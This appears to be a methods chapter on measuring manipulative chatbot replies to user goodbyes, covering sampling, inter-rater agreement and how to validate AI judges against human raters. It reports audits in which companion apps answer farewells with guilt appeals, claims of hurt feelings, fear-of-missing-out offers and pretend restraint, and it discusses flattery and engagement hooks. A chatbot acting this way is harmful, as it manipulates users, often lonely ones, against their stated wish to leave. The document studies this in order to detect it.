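### Choosing which replies to label

A simple random sample is the easiest to interpret, because every reply in the population has the same chance of selection. But it may contain very few manipulative replies, and most of those may come from the busiest app.

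A stratified sample fixes the second problem. The agency divides the replies into groups, for example by app and by whether the user had already said goodbye once, and draws a set number from each so that every group has enough replies to check agreement. Agreement may well differ between groups, since a guilt appeal is probably easier to recognise from a companion app than from a customer-service bot.

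An enriched sample deliberately over-represents likely cases. Suppose the agency has 10,000 farewell replies and a phrase search marks 500 of them as suspicious. The agency labels 200 of the 500 (a 40% chance of selection for each) and 200 of the other 9,500 (about 2.1%). Raters flag 80 in the suspicious group and 4 in the other, so the raw rate is 84/400, or 21%. But each flagged reply from the suspicious group represents 2.5 replies in the population, and each one from the other group represents 47.5. The estimated population rate is therefore 390 in 10,000, or 3.9%.

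Raters flagged 84 of 400 replies, or 21%, but that count alone is not enough to calculate the 3.9% figure. The agency therefore needs to record each reply's selection probability when it draws the sample. It should reserve any hand-picked examples for training.

### How many replies and how many raters

To plan a study of agreement, the agency can turn the approximate formula for the standard error of κ around:

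number of items = observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) × [1.96 / (margin × (1 − chance agreement))]²

The margin is the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval. The pilot provides rough values for observed and chance agreement. With A and B's figures (0.90 and 0.745) and a target margin of 0.10, the required sample is 0.09 × [1.96/0.0255]², or about 532 replies. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

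This formula hides the real constraint, which is the number of positive items. A more direct calculation looks only at the replies that at least one rater flagged and asks how many of them both raters flagged. For A and B this was 20 out of 40, or 50%, with a margin of about 15 percentage points. The 160 replies that neither flagged do not enter the calculation at all. To bring the margin down to 10 points, the agency needs about 96 replies that at least one rater has flagged, however many harmless ones it has to read to find them:

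| Share of replies flagged by at least one rater | Replies needed for 96 flagged ones | Total time for two raters at a minute per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480 | 16 hours |
| 5% | 1,920 | 64 hours |
| 2% | 4,800 | 160 hours |

The same constraint applies when the agency tests a classifier. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 50 manipulative replies has a margin of error of about 11 points, whether the sample also includes 450 harmless replies or 45,000. This is the main argument for enrichment, and it is strong when a behaviour is rare.

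Labelling more replies can't make up for having too few raters. If two raters often disagree, nobody can tell which of them is unusual. A third rater makes it possible to see whether one person disagrees with both of the others. The agency needs several raters if it wants to claim that trained people in general can apply its codebook, because the interval for κ reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of replies, not from the choice of raters.

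It also has to decide how far the raters' work should overlap. Suppose it can afford 1,200 labels from three raters, 400 each:

| Design | Different replies | Labels per reply | Replies that any two raters share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 400 | 3 | 400 |
| Rotating pairs | 600 | 2 | 200 |
| Shared core of 150, the rest divided up | 900 | 3 in the core, 1 elsewhere | 150 |

Full overlap gives the best evidence about each pair of raters and allows a majority vote on every reply, so it suits reference labels for testing a classifier. Rotating pairs cover more replies and still show every disagreement within a pair, but someone has to settle the ties. A shared core covers the most replies but leaves 750 labels that nobody has checked. If one reply in five is flagged by at least one member of a pair, the core contains only about 30 flagged replies per pair.

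If only some replies are rated by more than one person, the agency should choose those shared replies at random, spread them through the whole annotation period and not tell the raters which ones they are. Raters may take more care over a reply if they know a colleague will see it too. If all the shared replies come first, the coefficient measures agreement only while the training is still fresh.

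### The audit of companion-app farewells

De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps. For each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user. It opened with a casual remark and kept the chat going for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the app's reply. Two of the authors labelled all 1,200 replies for six tactics:

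- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon ("premature exit")
- holding out a benefit for staying, which the paper calls fear of missing out
- implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer questions
- carrying on as if there had been no goodbye
- claiming to restrain the user, for example by grabbing an arm

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | Agreement (α) |
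|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | 0.99 |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | 0.97 |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | 0.99 |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | 0.99 |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 0.91 |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

The widely quoted figure of 37.4% covers the first five apps (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers it to 31.2%.

Having two people read every reply is a real strength, because the figure contains no classifier error, such as misread sarcasm. De Freitas's later research on how users react when a companion app changes relied on a language model instead. According to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), the model labelled 54,861 forum posts and two authors checked 350 of them, or about one in 157. That was probably the only practical way to handle so many posts, but the results depend on how accurately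 the model labelled the rest.

The agreement figures in the farewell audit are harder to interpret because the paper uses α both for agreement between its coders and for the consistency of its questionnaires, where the symbol normally means Cronbach's alpha. The published figures imply about 10 disagreements in 1,200 replies if the coders' α is Krippendorff's and refers to the yes/no label, or about 20 if it is Cronbach's. Both counts are remarkably low. The 1.00 for Flourish is uninformative because neither coder found any manipulation there, and Krippendorff's α is undefined when every label is the same.

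The task was fairly easy, which may partly explain the agreement. The replies were short, they all followed a goodbye, and some tactics, such as grabbing the user's arm, were obvious. But the two coders had also built the categories from the same replies they then labelled, so the pilot and the main sample were in effect the same. Their α shows that two people who had developed a scheme together could agree when applying it to the replies it came from, but it can't show whether strangers would reach the same labels from the paper's one-line definitions. Strangers could easily disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot saying "Off to bed?" counts as "Directly pressuring the user to answer by asking questions".

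A later experiment in the same paper provides a partial check. The researchers showed 1,137 people a goodbye followed by either a neutral reply or an example of one of five tactics. On average, people rated all five examples, including the one for premature exit, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. So outsiders recognise the tactics in clear examples. But each tactic had only one example, and the ratings don't show which of the 374 replies people would consider manipulative.

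Readers who consider premature-exit replies such as "You're leaving already?" harmless can make a rough correction. Premature exit was the most common tactic and appeared in 128 of the 374 replies. Some replies contained more than one tactic, but the published percentages limit how many. Without premature exit, the share of manipulative goodbyes for the five apps would be lower, but still between about 25% and 27%.

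The researchers analysed only the replies on which both coders agreed. There were 10 or 20 disagreements, so even if every disputed reply was manipulative, the manipulative share would rise from 37.4% by at most about two points. In a study with ordinary levels of disagreement, the same rule could remove a quarter of the sample.

The paper's description of the coding also doesn't mention hiding the app's name, although the authors expected an app designed for wellbeing to behave better. Knowing that a reply came from Flourish might have made them read it more kindly. It is hard to believe this explains the whole gap between 0% and 59%, but it could affect comparisons where the rates are closer.

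The audit's results may not carry over to real users. A language model wrote the user's side of each conversation up to the goodbye, which came from a list, so only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". Each conversation also began on a new account or in a new chat. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may get quite different replies to a goodbye, and the audit can't show whether they would be more or less manipulative. In the researchers' own data on three apps, only about a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, so many sessions may end without a farewell for the app to answer.

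The 37.4% also weights five apps equally, however many people use each one. PolyBuzz and Talkie produced 232 of the 374 manipulative replies, and 23.7% of the other three apps' replies were manipulative. The audit is good evidence that several popular apps often answered a goodbye with these tactics in mid-2025, and that one did not, but it does not provide a rate for companion apps in general.

People tend to leave out these conditions when they repeat the figure. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gave it as more than 37% of conversations in which "users announced their intent to leave", without saying that GPT-4o had played the users. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, rounded it to "nearly 40% of the time" and listed the five apps without mentioning Flourish. The paper's closing discussion calls it "nearly half". The announcement for HBS AI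 Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an August webinar with De Freitas, more carefully describes the share as over one-third. The announcement names no journal, and the paper does not seem to have appeared in one by October 2026.

### MentalManip and its successors

*MentalManip*, an older dataset, followed more of the protocol but reached much lower agreement. It gave its 17 student annotators tutorials and varied the pairings so that the same two people did not keep labelling the same dialogues. Fleiss' κ for whether a dialogue contained manipulation was 0.596. The researchers had expected about this level of agreement because judgements of manipulation are so subjective.

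Agreement in the original labelling may have been lower than the reported κ of 0.596. The students labelled 4,876 dialogues, and a quality review reduced these to 4,000. All three annotators agreed on 2,915 of the remaining dialogues, and a κ calculated from the published proportions for those 4,000 matches the reported value almost exactly. The reported κ therefore seems to exclude the 876 dialogues removed in the review. If the reviewers removed some of them because the labels looked unreliable, they also removed evidence of disagreement.

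*MentalManip* also shows how much enrichment can raise the share of manipulative cases in a sample. Manipulation is fairly rare in film dialogue, so the researchers searched for 175 key phrases and used a classifier to find likely cases. By majority vote, about 70% of the final dialogues were manipulative. That share suits a dataset meant for training and testing detection programs, but nobody can convert it into a rate for films without selection probabilities. The search also shows the risk of relying on a classifier alone. In the first step, GPT-4 flagged 1,378 dialogues as manipulative, but when the researchers read them, they agreed about only 464, or 34%.

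Later datasets differ from earlier ones mainly in the source of their dialogue. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduced MultiManip, a deliberately balanced set of manipulative and non-manipulative conversations among several people on reality shows. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) presented ReaMent, which has 5,000 dialogues from web videos, and compared it with LegalCon, which has 1,038 from courtrooms. In all of these datasets, people manipulate other people, so a classifier trained on them may not recognise manipulation by a chatbot, such as a claim to be lonely.

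*ReaMent* filtered out low-quality labels and, like *MentalManip*, includes a separate subset on which all the annotators agreed. Such a subset is convenient for testing a classifier, but it leaves out the dialogues that people found hardest. In *MentalManip*, annotators split two to one on 1,085 of the 4,000 dialogues, and in about 800 of those the majority saw manipulation and the third annotator did not.

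## When competent raters disagree about what counts as manipulation

A two-to-one vote, like those in *MentalManip*, doesn't show why the third annotator disagreed. That person may have misread the dialogue or noticed something the other two missed. The agency needs to know the cause of a split before deciding what to do about it.

### Four sources of disagreement

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. Four of the problems they describe are slips, unclear rules, missing context and different standards, although they use more technical names. With invented farewell replies, these look like this:

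| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One rater skims a long reply and misses its last line, "I'll cry if you go" | Correct the label |
| Unclear rule | "Leave and I'll haunt you!" is a joke, and the codebook doesn't mention jokes | Add a rule and relabel similar replies |
| Missing context | "You promised to stay until ten" may be true or invented, and raters can't see the earlier chat | Show raters more of the conversation, or record that they can't tell |
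| Different standards | Two raters understand "You're leaving already?" in the same way, but only one thinks it puts unfair pressure on the user | Choose a standard openly, or keep both labels |

Confusing these sources of disagreement can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of raters. If the instructions were unclear, new raters would have disagreed just as much.

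Disagreement caused by missing context is especially easy to mistake for a difference in standards. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. Two raters who imagine different writers will disagree, but they might agree if they knew who the writer was.

### How to tell them apart

Having raters label some items twice is the simplest check for slips, but few researchers do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported this check. One study that did it is *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people compared pairs of AI responses on five-point scales. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their own scores changed by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. But different people's scores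 for similarity of meaning correlated at only 0.45. Slips therefore probably explain little of that disagreement, although an average change and a correlation are not directly comparable.

Having raters label the same item twice can't show whether they disagree because the rules are unclear or because their standards differ. A rater who has privately decided that jokes count as manipulation will flag the same joke both times, even if the rules are unclear about jokes.

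Patterns across raters and items can suggest why raters disagree. In the agency's original sample, A and B each flagged 10 replies that the other did not. If eight of A's 10 were jokes and eight of B's were questions, the codebook probably needs rules for jokes and questions. If the 20 replies had nothing in common, slips would be a more likely cause. If A had flagged all 20 and B none, A would probably have a lower threshold than B. If a larger panel keeps splitting over the same few replies, the agency should check whether those replies lack context.

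Written reasons are a more direct way to tell mistakes from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters labelled whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations held up. Fewer items had more than one label after raters reviewed their own explanations, and fewer still after they reviewed everyone else's. A rater who rejects their own explanation has probably found a mistake. Rejection by other raters is weaker evidence of a mistake, because they may have a different standard.

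Discussion can also show that two raters don't really disagree. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their differences. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues also found subjectivity to be the main source of disagreement about offensive language.

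The agency could finish by asking A to label some new replies by B's standard. If A can do this accurately but still thinks the standard is wrong, the two raters understand each other and more training won't help.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree about how AI should respond to people with mental-health problems. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction, and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then independently rated every response on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

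The pooled intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. When calculated separately, the correlations for the eight scales averaged 0.21, ranging from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a response states the AI's limits. Pooling probably raises the figure because the psychiatrists agreed that some scales deserved higher scores than others.

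The psychiatrists' scores typically deviated by only about half a point, despite these low values. If most responses were of similar quality, the intraclass correlation would be low for the same reason that κ is low when a behaviour is rare.

The boundaries scale provides the best evidence that the disagreement was systematic. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, while Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Careless mistakes would not produce such a regular pattern. Interviews after the rating showed that Expert C had given high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

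Krippendorff's α for this scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative α. If one rater gave every response a 2 and another gave every response a 4, α would be about −1, even though the two raters had not ranked any responses in opposite orders.

The paper traces the wider disagreement to three clinical frameworks. Expert A looked first for possible harm, Expert B asked whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and Expert C emphasised cultural context. This explanation is plausible, but only one expert used each framework, so the study can't separate the framework's effect from the individual's. The psychiatrists also rated each response only once, so nobody knows how consistently they would have rated the same response again.

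Some of the supporting evidence is also doubtful. Jafari and colleagues say that Expert C saw the responses as both less helpful and more harmful, because C gave the highest scores on the two harm scales (4.73 and 4.78). But they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that C saw the least harm. This second reading seems more likely, because the published gaps between raters imply that Expert A also averaged at least 4.0 on both harm scales, and they report that A generally passed responses that avoided active harm. The case for clinical frameworks therefore rests mainly on the boundaries scale and the interviews.

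### How far this applies to manipulation

Labelling manipulation involves similar judgements. One rater may think a companion app should regularly remind a lonely user that it is a program, while another may find this cold and unnecessary. Both could read the same codebook carefully and still disagree about whether a reply "misrepresents the chatbot's nature".

But the disagreement over boundaries was partly a problem with the rule. Experts A and C would probably have given nearly identical answers to the question "Does the response say that it comes from an AI?", while still disagreeing about whether it should. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt agreement on broad labels such as "manipulative" than on specific ones such as "says it will miss the user". The experts also did not rate manipulation, so 0.269 does not predict how well raters would agree on it.

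Five students labelled each dialogue for manipulation in MultiManip, the reality-show dataset in *SELF-PERCEPT*, and Fleiss' κ was 0.429. The raters found shaming and anger fairly easy to recognise but struggled with accusation, denial and feigning innocence. Recognising those three tactics often depends on facts outside the dialogue, such as whether an accusation is true or a denial is honest. Missing context could therefore explain some of the disagreement that looks like a difference in standards.

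### One correct label, or all of them

One response to disagreement is to improve the rules and adjudicate until each item has a single label. Measuring how common manipulation is requires a definition of it, and raters can apply a definition they dislike, just as a driver who thinks a speed limit is too low can still tell whether someone broke it. Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions and revised categories even when the disagreement is subjective.

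Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would work for their psychiatrists. They argue that agreement after longer training might measure how well a group conforms, and that adjudication would require someone to abandon a reasonable clinical philosophy. Averaging doesn't help either, because the average of Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2 is a score that neither would give. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their framework beforehand and keeping the ratings from each framework separate.

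Other researchers treat disagreement as information. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that even experts who had developed a scheme for judging arguments reached only low to moderate agreement when they used it. The paper calls for datasets to include every rater's labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to label alike and models each group's view, so that the majority view doesn't replace the others.

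Keeping every label preserves raters' mistakes along with their real disagreements, and the resulting distribution describes only the people who rated the items. With five raters, the distribution is also imprecise. If three flag a reply, the share of similar raters who would flag it could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

The agency can combine the two approaches. It should first correct slips, clarify unclear rules and supply missing context, because nobody benefits from preserving disagreements with these causes. It can then choose one standard for its headline figure and publish the individual labels, so that readers who prefer another standard can recalculate the figure.

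### A vote of three to two

Suppose three of five raters label "You're leaving already?" as manipulative and two do not. There are several ways to record this:

- **Majority vote** makes the reply manipulative, exactly as if all five had agreed. If 60% of all suitable raters would flag it, a new panel of five would still reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time.
- **A soft label** records the share of raters who flagged it, here 0.6. This doesn't mean that the reply is 60% manipulative, or that it has a 60% chance of being manipulative.
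- **A "contested" category** keeps it apart from the clear cases. The agency has to decide in advance how close a vote must be to count as contested. Here it includes any vote of three to two, in either direction.

The choice can change the prevalence figure a great deal. Suppose the five raters label 200 farewell replies:

| Raters who said "manipulative" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
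| Replies | 12 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 128 |

The same 1,000 labels produce all of these figures:

| Rule | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Manipulative if any rater says so | 36% |
| Manipulative if a majority says so | 16% |
| Manipulative only if all five say so | 6% |
| Average of the soft labels | 18.4% |
| Separate contested category | 10% manipulative, 14% contested |

The published counts for *MentalManip* show a similar spread. About 50% of its dialogues count as manipulative if all three annotators must agree, 70% by majority vote and 78% if one annotator is enough.

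The rule for combining raters' labels can change which app looks worse. Suppose all five raters flag the same 10% of one app's replies, two of the five flag the same 30% of another app's replies, and nobody flags the rest. By majority vote, the rates are 10% for the first app and 0% for the second. If one rater's flag is enough, they are 10% and 30%.

Counting a reply as manipulative when any rater flags it makes the measured rate depend on the size of the panel. If each of five raters independently flags 3% of harmless replies by mistake, at least one of them will flag about 14% of those replies. This rule is useful for finding replies that deserve a second look, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. Requiring unanimity instead lets one careless rater remove a clear case from the count.

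### When more than one answer is reasonable

A single rater may also think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most labelling tasks hide it by forcing raters to choose one answer.

For example, the raters who voted three to two on "You're leaving already?" might really disagree, with three sure that it is manipulative and two sure that it isn't. Or all five might agree that either answer is reasonable, and three happened to choose "yes".

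Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, and call the selected answers a response set. In the first case, 60% of the raters would include "yes" and 40% would include "no". In the second, everyone would include both. The agency could get the same information by adding an "either is reasonable" option to its yes/no question. It should keep this option separate from "can't tell", which means the rater needs more context.

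This matters when researchers test an AI judge. If people tend to choose "yes" when both answers are reasonable and the judge tends to choose "no", the judge will be marked wrong for labels that nobody thinks are wrong. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with the usual forced-choice tests could perform as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. That was the worst case, so the typical loss may be much smaller.

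An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), also reports that forced choices underestimated prevalence in simulations. But a response set can only add to the "yes" answers, because it also includes people who would have chosen "no" if they had to pick one. Whether the lower forced-choice figure is an underestimate depends on what the agency means to count. "Could reasonably be called manipulative" is broader than "is manipulative", and the agency should say which it is using. Guerdan and colleagues similarly say that setting the share of raters needed to count an item is a policy decision.

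### Who should rate

The choice of raters also affects what the percentage means. Labels from trained raters can support a claim about how often an app breaks a written rule, but a claim that users would feel manipulated needs labels from users.

Experts may notice tactics that other people miss, but they can still disagree with each other, as the three psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers and peer supporters may judge responses differently from experts, and experts and lay raters did disagree in the DeepMind study of manipulative cues. Jafari and colleagues also cite DICES, a 2023 dataset of ratings of chatbot safety, in which raters' demographic characteristics predicted some of their disagreements. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* found pronounced differences both between groups of raters and within them, so one member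 can't represent a whole group.

A general sample of users has a different weakness, because it can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 10% of an app's users are very lonely, and all of them find a particular reply coercive while nobody else does. A random panel of five users would have less than a 1% chance of flagging that reply by majority vote. If the agency wants to know how the app treats lonely users, it should recruit a panel of them, have several members rate each reply, and report that panel's results separately.

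The person who had the conversation knows things that no outside rater can, such as whether they really promised to stay until ten or asked the character to beg. The agency could ask users for these facts afterwards and pass the answers to its raters. But users may overlook a tactic while chatting, as many participants in *AI Watchdog* seem to have done. The agency could also ask users whether they felt pressured, but it should report that as a separate measure.

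Screening raters can unintentionally narrow the range of views on a panel. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* required candidates to match at least 85% of the labels on 100 *MentalManip* dialogues that the original student annotators had labelled unanimously. Most of those dialogues were probably clear cases, but the test could still exclude careful people whose standard differed from theirs. To check for this, an agency that screens its raters should report how many people failed and read some of their reasons.

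## Testing an AI judge against human raters

The agency has now settled on a standard and chosen its raters. Before it lets an AI judge label thousands of farewell replies, it needs to know how often the judge's labels match those of careful people, and where they differ.

### Running the test

The agency splits its human-labelled replies into a development set and a test set. It uses the development set to choose the judge's model, write the prompt and, if the judge returns a score, set the threshold for flagging a reply. It then records the exact model version, prompt and settings, and stops changing them.

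The test set must not be used to make these choices. Suppose the agency tries ten prompts, and each would match people on 80% of replies in the long run. On a test set of 100 replies, sampling error typically moves each result by about four percentage points. If the ten results vary independently, the best of them will average about 86%, and an agency that used the test set to pick its prompt would report that figure instead of 80%.

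At least three people then label the test set independently, without seeing the judge's labels. The judge should get the same material as they do. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on how a chatbot's reputation affects its users, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label each user message as "collaborative" or "directive". The prompt included at most 400 characters of the chatbot's previous reply. A message like "keep the third one" is hard to classify if the third item was cut off.

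The test set needs enough manipulative replies to measure sensitivity and, when the behaviour is rare, many harmless ones to measure the false-flag rate. A judge that wrongly flags none of 14 harmless replies could still have a false-flag rate as high as 19%. If it wrongly flags none of 300, that limit falls to 1%.

In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked their AI judge on too few responses from the most common category to detect rare mislabelling. They sent four chatbots messages from imaginary users who described manipulative, narcissistic or callous behaviour and wanted approval. GPT-4o labelled 90% of the 768 responses "corrective" and only 29 "reinforcing". On a sample of 55 responses, its labels agreed well with the majority label of three people (κ = 0.77). But the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 25%, so the four labels must have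 been roughly equally common in that sample, which leaves only about 14 corrective responses. If GPT-4o mislabelled just 2% of all corrective responses as reinforcing, about half of its 29 "reinforcing" labels would be wrong, and a sample of 14 would probably contain no such error.

For each label, the agency should report the counts, the judge's sensitivity and specificity against the majority of the agency's raters, and the judge's κ with each rater. κ alone doesn't show whether the judge flags too many replies or too few.

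The agency should repeat these calculations for each chatbot, language and type of conversation, because an average can hide a judge that works well on one company's replies and badly on another's. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *EUDAIMONIA*, which tested 26 chatbots against nine rules meant to stop them from posing as people, fostering attachment or prolonging conversations. Their judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and seven rows in their comparison were Anthropic models or settings. When GPT-5.4 labelled the same responses, it found more violations than Opus in every row, but the gap was 5.6 percentage points wider for Anthropic's rows. Part of that 5.6-point difference arises because the two judges also differ more on other companies' best-behaved models, which leaves about 4 points unexplained for the Claude Opus models. Determining which judge is right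 about those points would take human labels for each company's responses.

The agency has to run the test again whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes. Huang and colleagues gave Opus and GPT-5.4 identical instructions for flagging "engagement hooks" (tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for). Opus flagged 49.3% of the responses, while GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3%. The researchers had revised the instructions until Opus's labels matched their own, so it isn't surprising that GPT-5.4's labels differed.

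Small changes to the judge's prompt are easy to overlook. When Huang and colleagues later added four chatbots, their program could not read the judge's answer in 674 of 12,588 checks, so they reran those checks with a different prompt. The change is probably harmless because it affected only about 5% of the checks, but a validation of the original prompt doesn't cover them. If the agency reads the judge's errors on the test set and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the test set has become a development set, and the agency needs new replies for the next test.

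### The human ceiling

A judge's κ means little until the agency knows how well people agree with each other on the same replies. Researchers often call this figure the human ceiling, on the reasoning that a judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree among themselves. In three recent studies, the judge came close to the ceiling or fell somewhat short of it:

| Study | What the judge decided | Judge with people (κ) | People with each other (κ) |
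|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 90 responses | Whether a response broke a given rule | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, 180 further responses | The same | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What became of a claim that the user disputed | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Morabito and colleagues | Whether a user's message was collaborative or directive | "Fair" | "Moderate" |

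For the first of these results, six people worked in pairs, and each pair labelled 30 responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. With only 90 responses, the human κ has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.90, so the gap of 0.05 could easily be noise.

In the published counts, the two people in each pair agreed on 80 of the 90 responses. These were the clearest cases, and the judge's label differed from theirs on seven of them. In the second sample, it differed on 20 of the 156 responses where both people agreed.

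The same check changes the conclusion for *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. The judge and the human annotators appear tied, but the judge's value comes from 320 responses and the annotators' from a subset of 100. The two annotators agreed on 69 of those 100, and the judge matched their shared label on only 31 of the 69 (44.9%). Where the annotators disagreed, the judge can have matched at most one of them. Its average agreement with the two annotators on the subset was therefore at most 46.5%, compared with 69% between the annotators. If the published 44.9% is right, the apparent tie comes from comparing different sets of responses.

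Most of the difficulty was in judging how far a claim had been softened. When the researchers merged the four outcomes into "kept" and "dropped", the judge matched the label the annotators agreed on 85.2% of the time. The judge is therefore good enough to measure how often chatbots give way, but not how often they merely soften their position.

Morabito and colleagues' classifier did worse than human raters, who agreed with each other only moderately. One of their findings that depends on the classifier is that, when inventing funny acronyms, people who had been told their chatbot was worse than it really was wrote more collaborative messages than people who had been told it was better. The classifier's errors could have created part of this difference if it tends to label short messages as directive, because the people told that the chatbot was better also wrote shorter messages. Random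 labelling errors, by contrast, usually make a difference between groups look smaller.

### Why matching people is not enough

A judge can match the level of agreement between human raters and still miss many of the clearest cases. In the original sample, A and B both flagged 20 of the 200 farewell replies and disagreed on 20 (90% agreement, κ = 0.61). Suppose a judge misses every guilt appeal phrased as a joke, so it flags only 12 of the 20 replies that both people flagged. It also flags half of the replies that only A flagged, half of those that only B flagged, and no others.

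This judge agrees with A on 91% of replies, with a κ of 0.60, and its figures with B are identical. By the usual comparison it is as good as a human rater, yet it missed 40% of the replies that both people called guilt appeals. Its agreement figures remain high because it matches each person on half of the disputed replies, where A and B by definition never match each other. The lower the human agreement, the more disputed replies there are to offset such errors.

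The rate at which human raters agree with each other is not a ceiling on how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose two people each label 80% of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of replies, but a judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 80%. A judge that reaches only 68% may make as many errors as the people do, which is a poor result if it was meant to be more accurate than they are.

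Something like this may have happened with one of the rules in EUDAIMONIA, which forbids chatbots from imitating the hesitations and slang of human speech. Two human raters agreed with each other with a κ of only 0.47, but Opus agreed with them with a κ of 0.65. Opus may have applied the written rule more consistently than they did, but the sample was only 20 responses, so the difference may also have been luck.

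And, as with the rule about questions, a judge can match people perfectly on labels that are themselves wrong.

### Agreement for each label

Huang and colleagues ran their second check because the first had pooled all nine rules. It used 20 responses per rule, and these are the κ values for five of them:

| Rule forbids | Two people | Opus with people | GPT-5.4 with people | Gemini 3.1 Pro with people |
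|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details, such as a body or a home | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Engagement hooks | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Imitating human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The human raters recognised engagement hooks as easily as invented personal details, but the AI judges did not. Where the two raters agreed with each other, Opus matched them on all 19 invented-details responses but disagreed with them on 5 of 18 flattery responses. The researchers suggest that deciding whether praise goes beyond what a message deserves is the hardest judgement in their rules to automate.

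With only twenty responses per rule, the exact values could shift a good deal. But the pattern matters for anyone who wants to count dark patterns, because engagement hooks and flattery are much closer to manipulation than a chatbot's claim to have a garden. The pooled κ of 0.65 alone would make the judge look equally suited to every rule. The figures also don't show whether Opus flags too much or too little of a behaviour such as flattery.

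Both samples consisted of replies to a user's opening message. Huang and colleagues also used the judge on later turns, where it reads the whole conversation but must label only the last reply. That is a different task, so the judge needs to be checked on it separately.

### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two κ values by eye doesn't establish how close they need to be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal rule for deciding whether a judge could replace a human rater. The rule requires at least three people to have labelled the same items.

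With raters A, B and C, the test begins by setting C aside. For every reply, it scores C and the judge by how many of the other two raters each matches. C's advantage over the judge is the share of replies on which C scored higher minus the share on which the judge scored higher. The test repeats this with A set aside, and again with B.

The test allows the judge to be somewhat worse than a person because its labels are much cheaper. Researchers choose a margin, ε (epsilon), before running the test, and the judge wins against C if the data show that C's advantage is smaller than ε. Calderon and co-authors suggest a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, or two out of three here.

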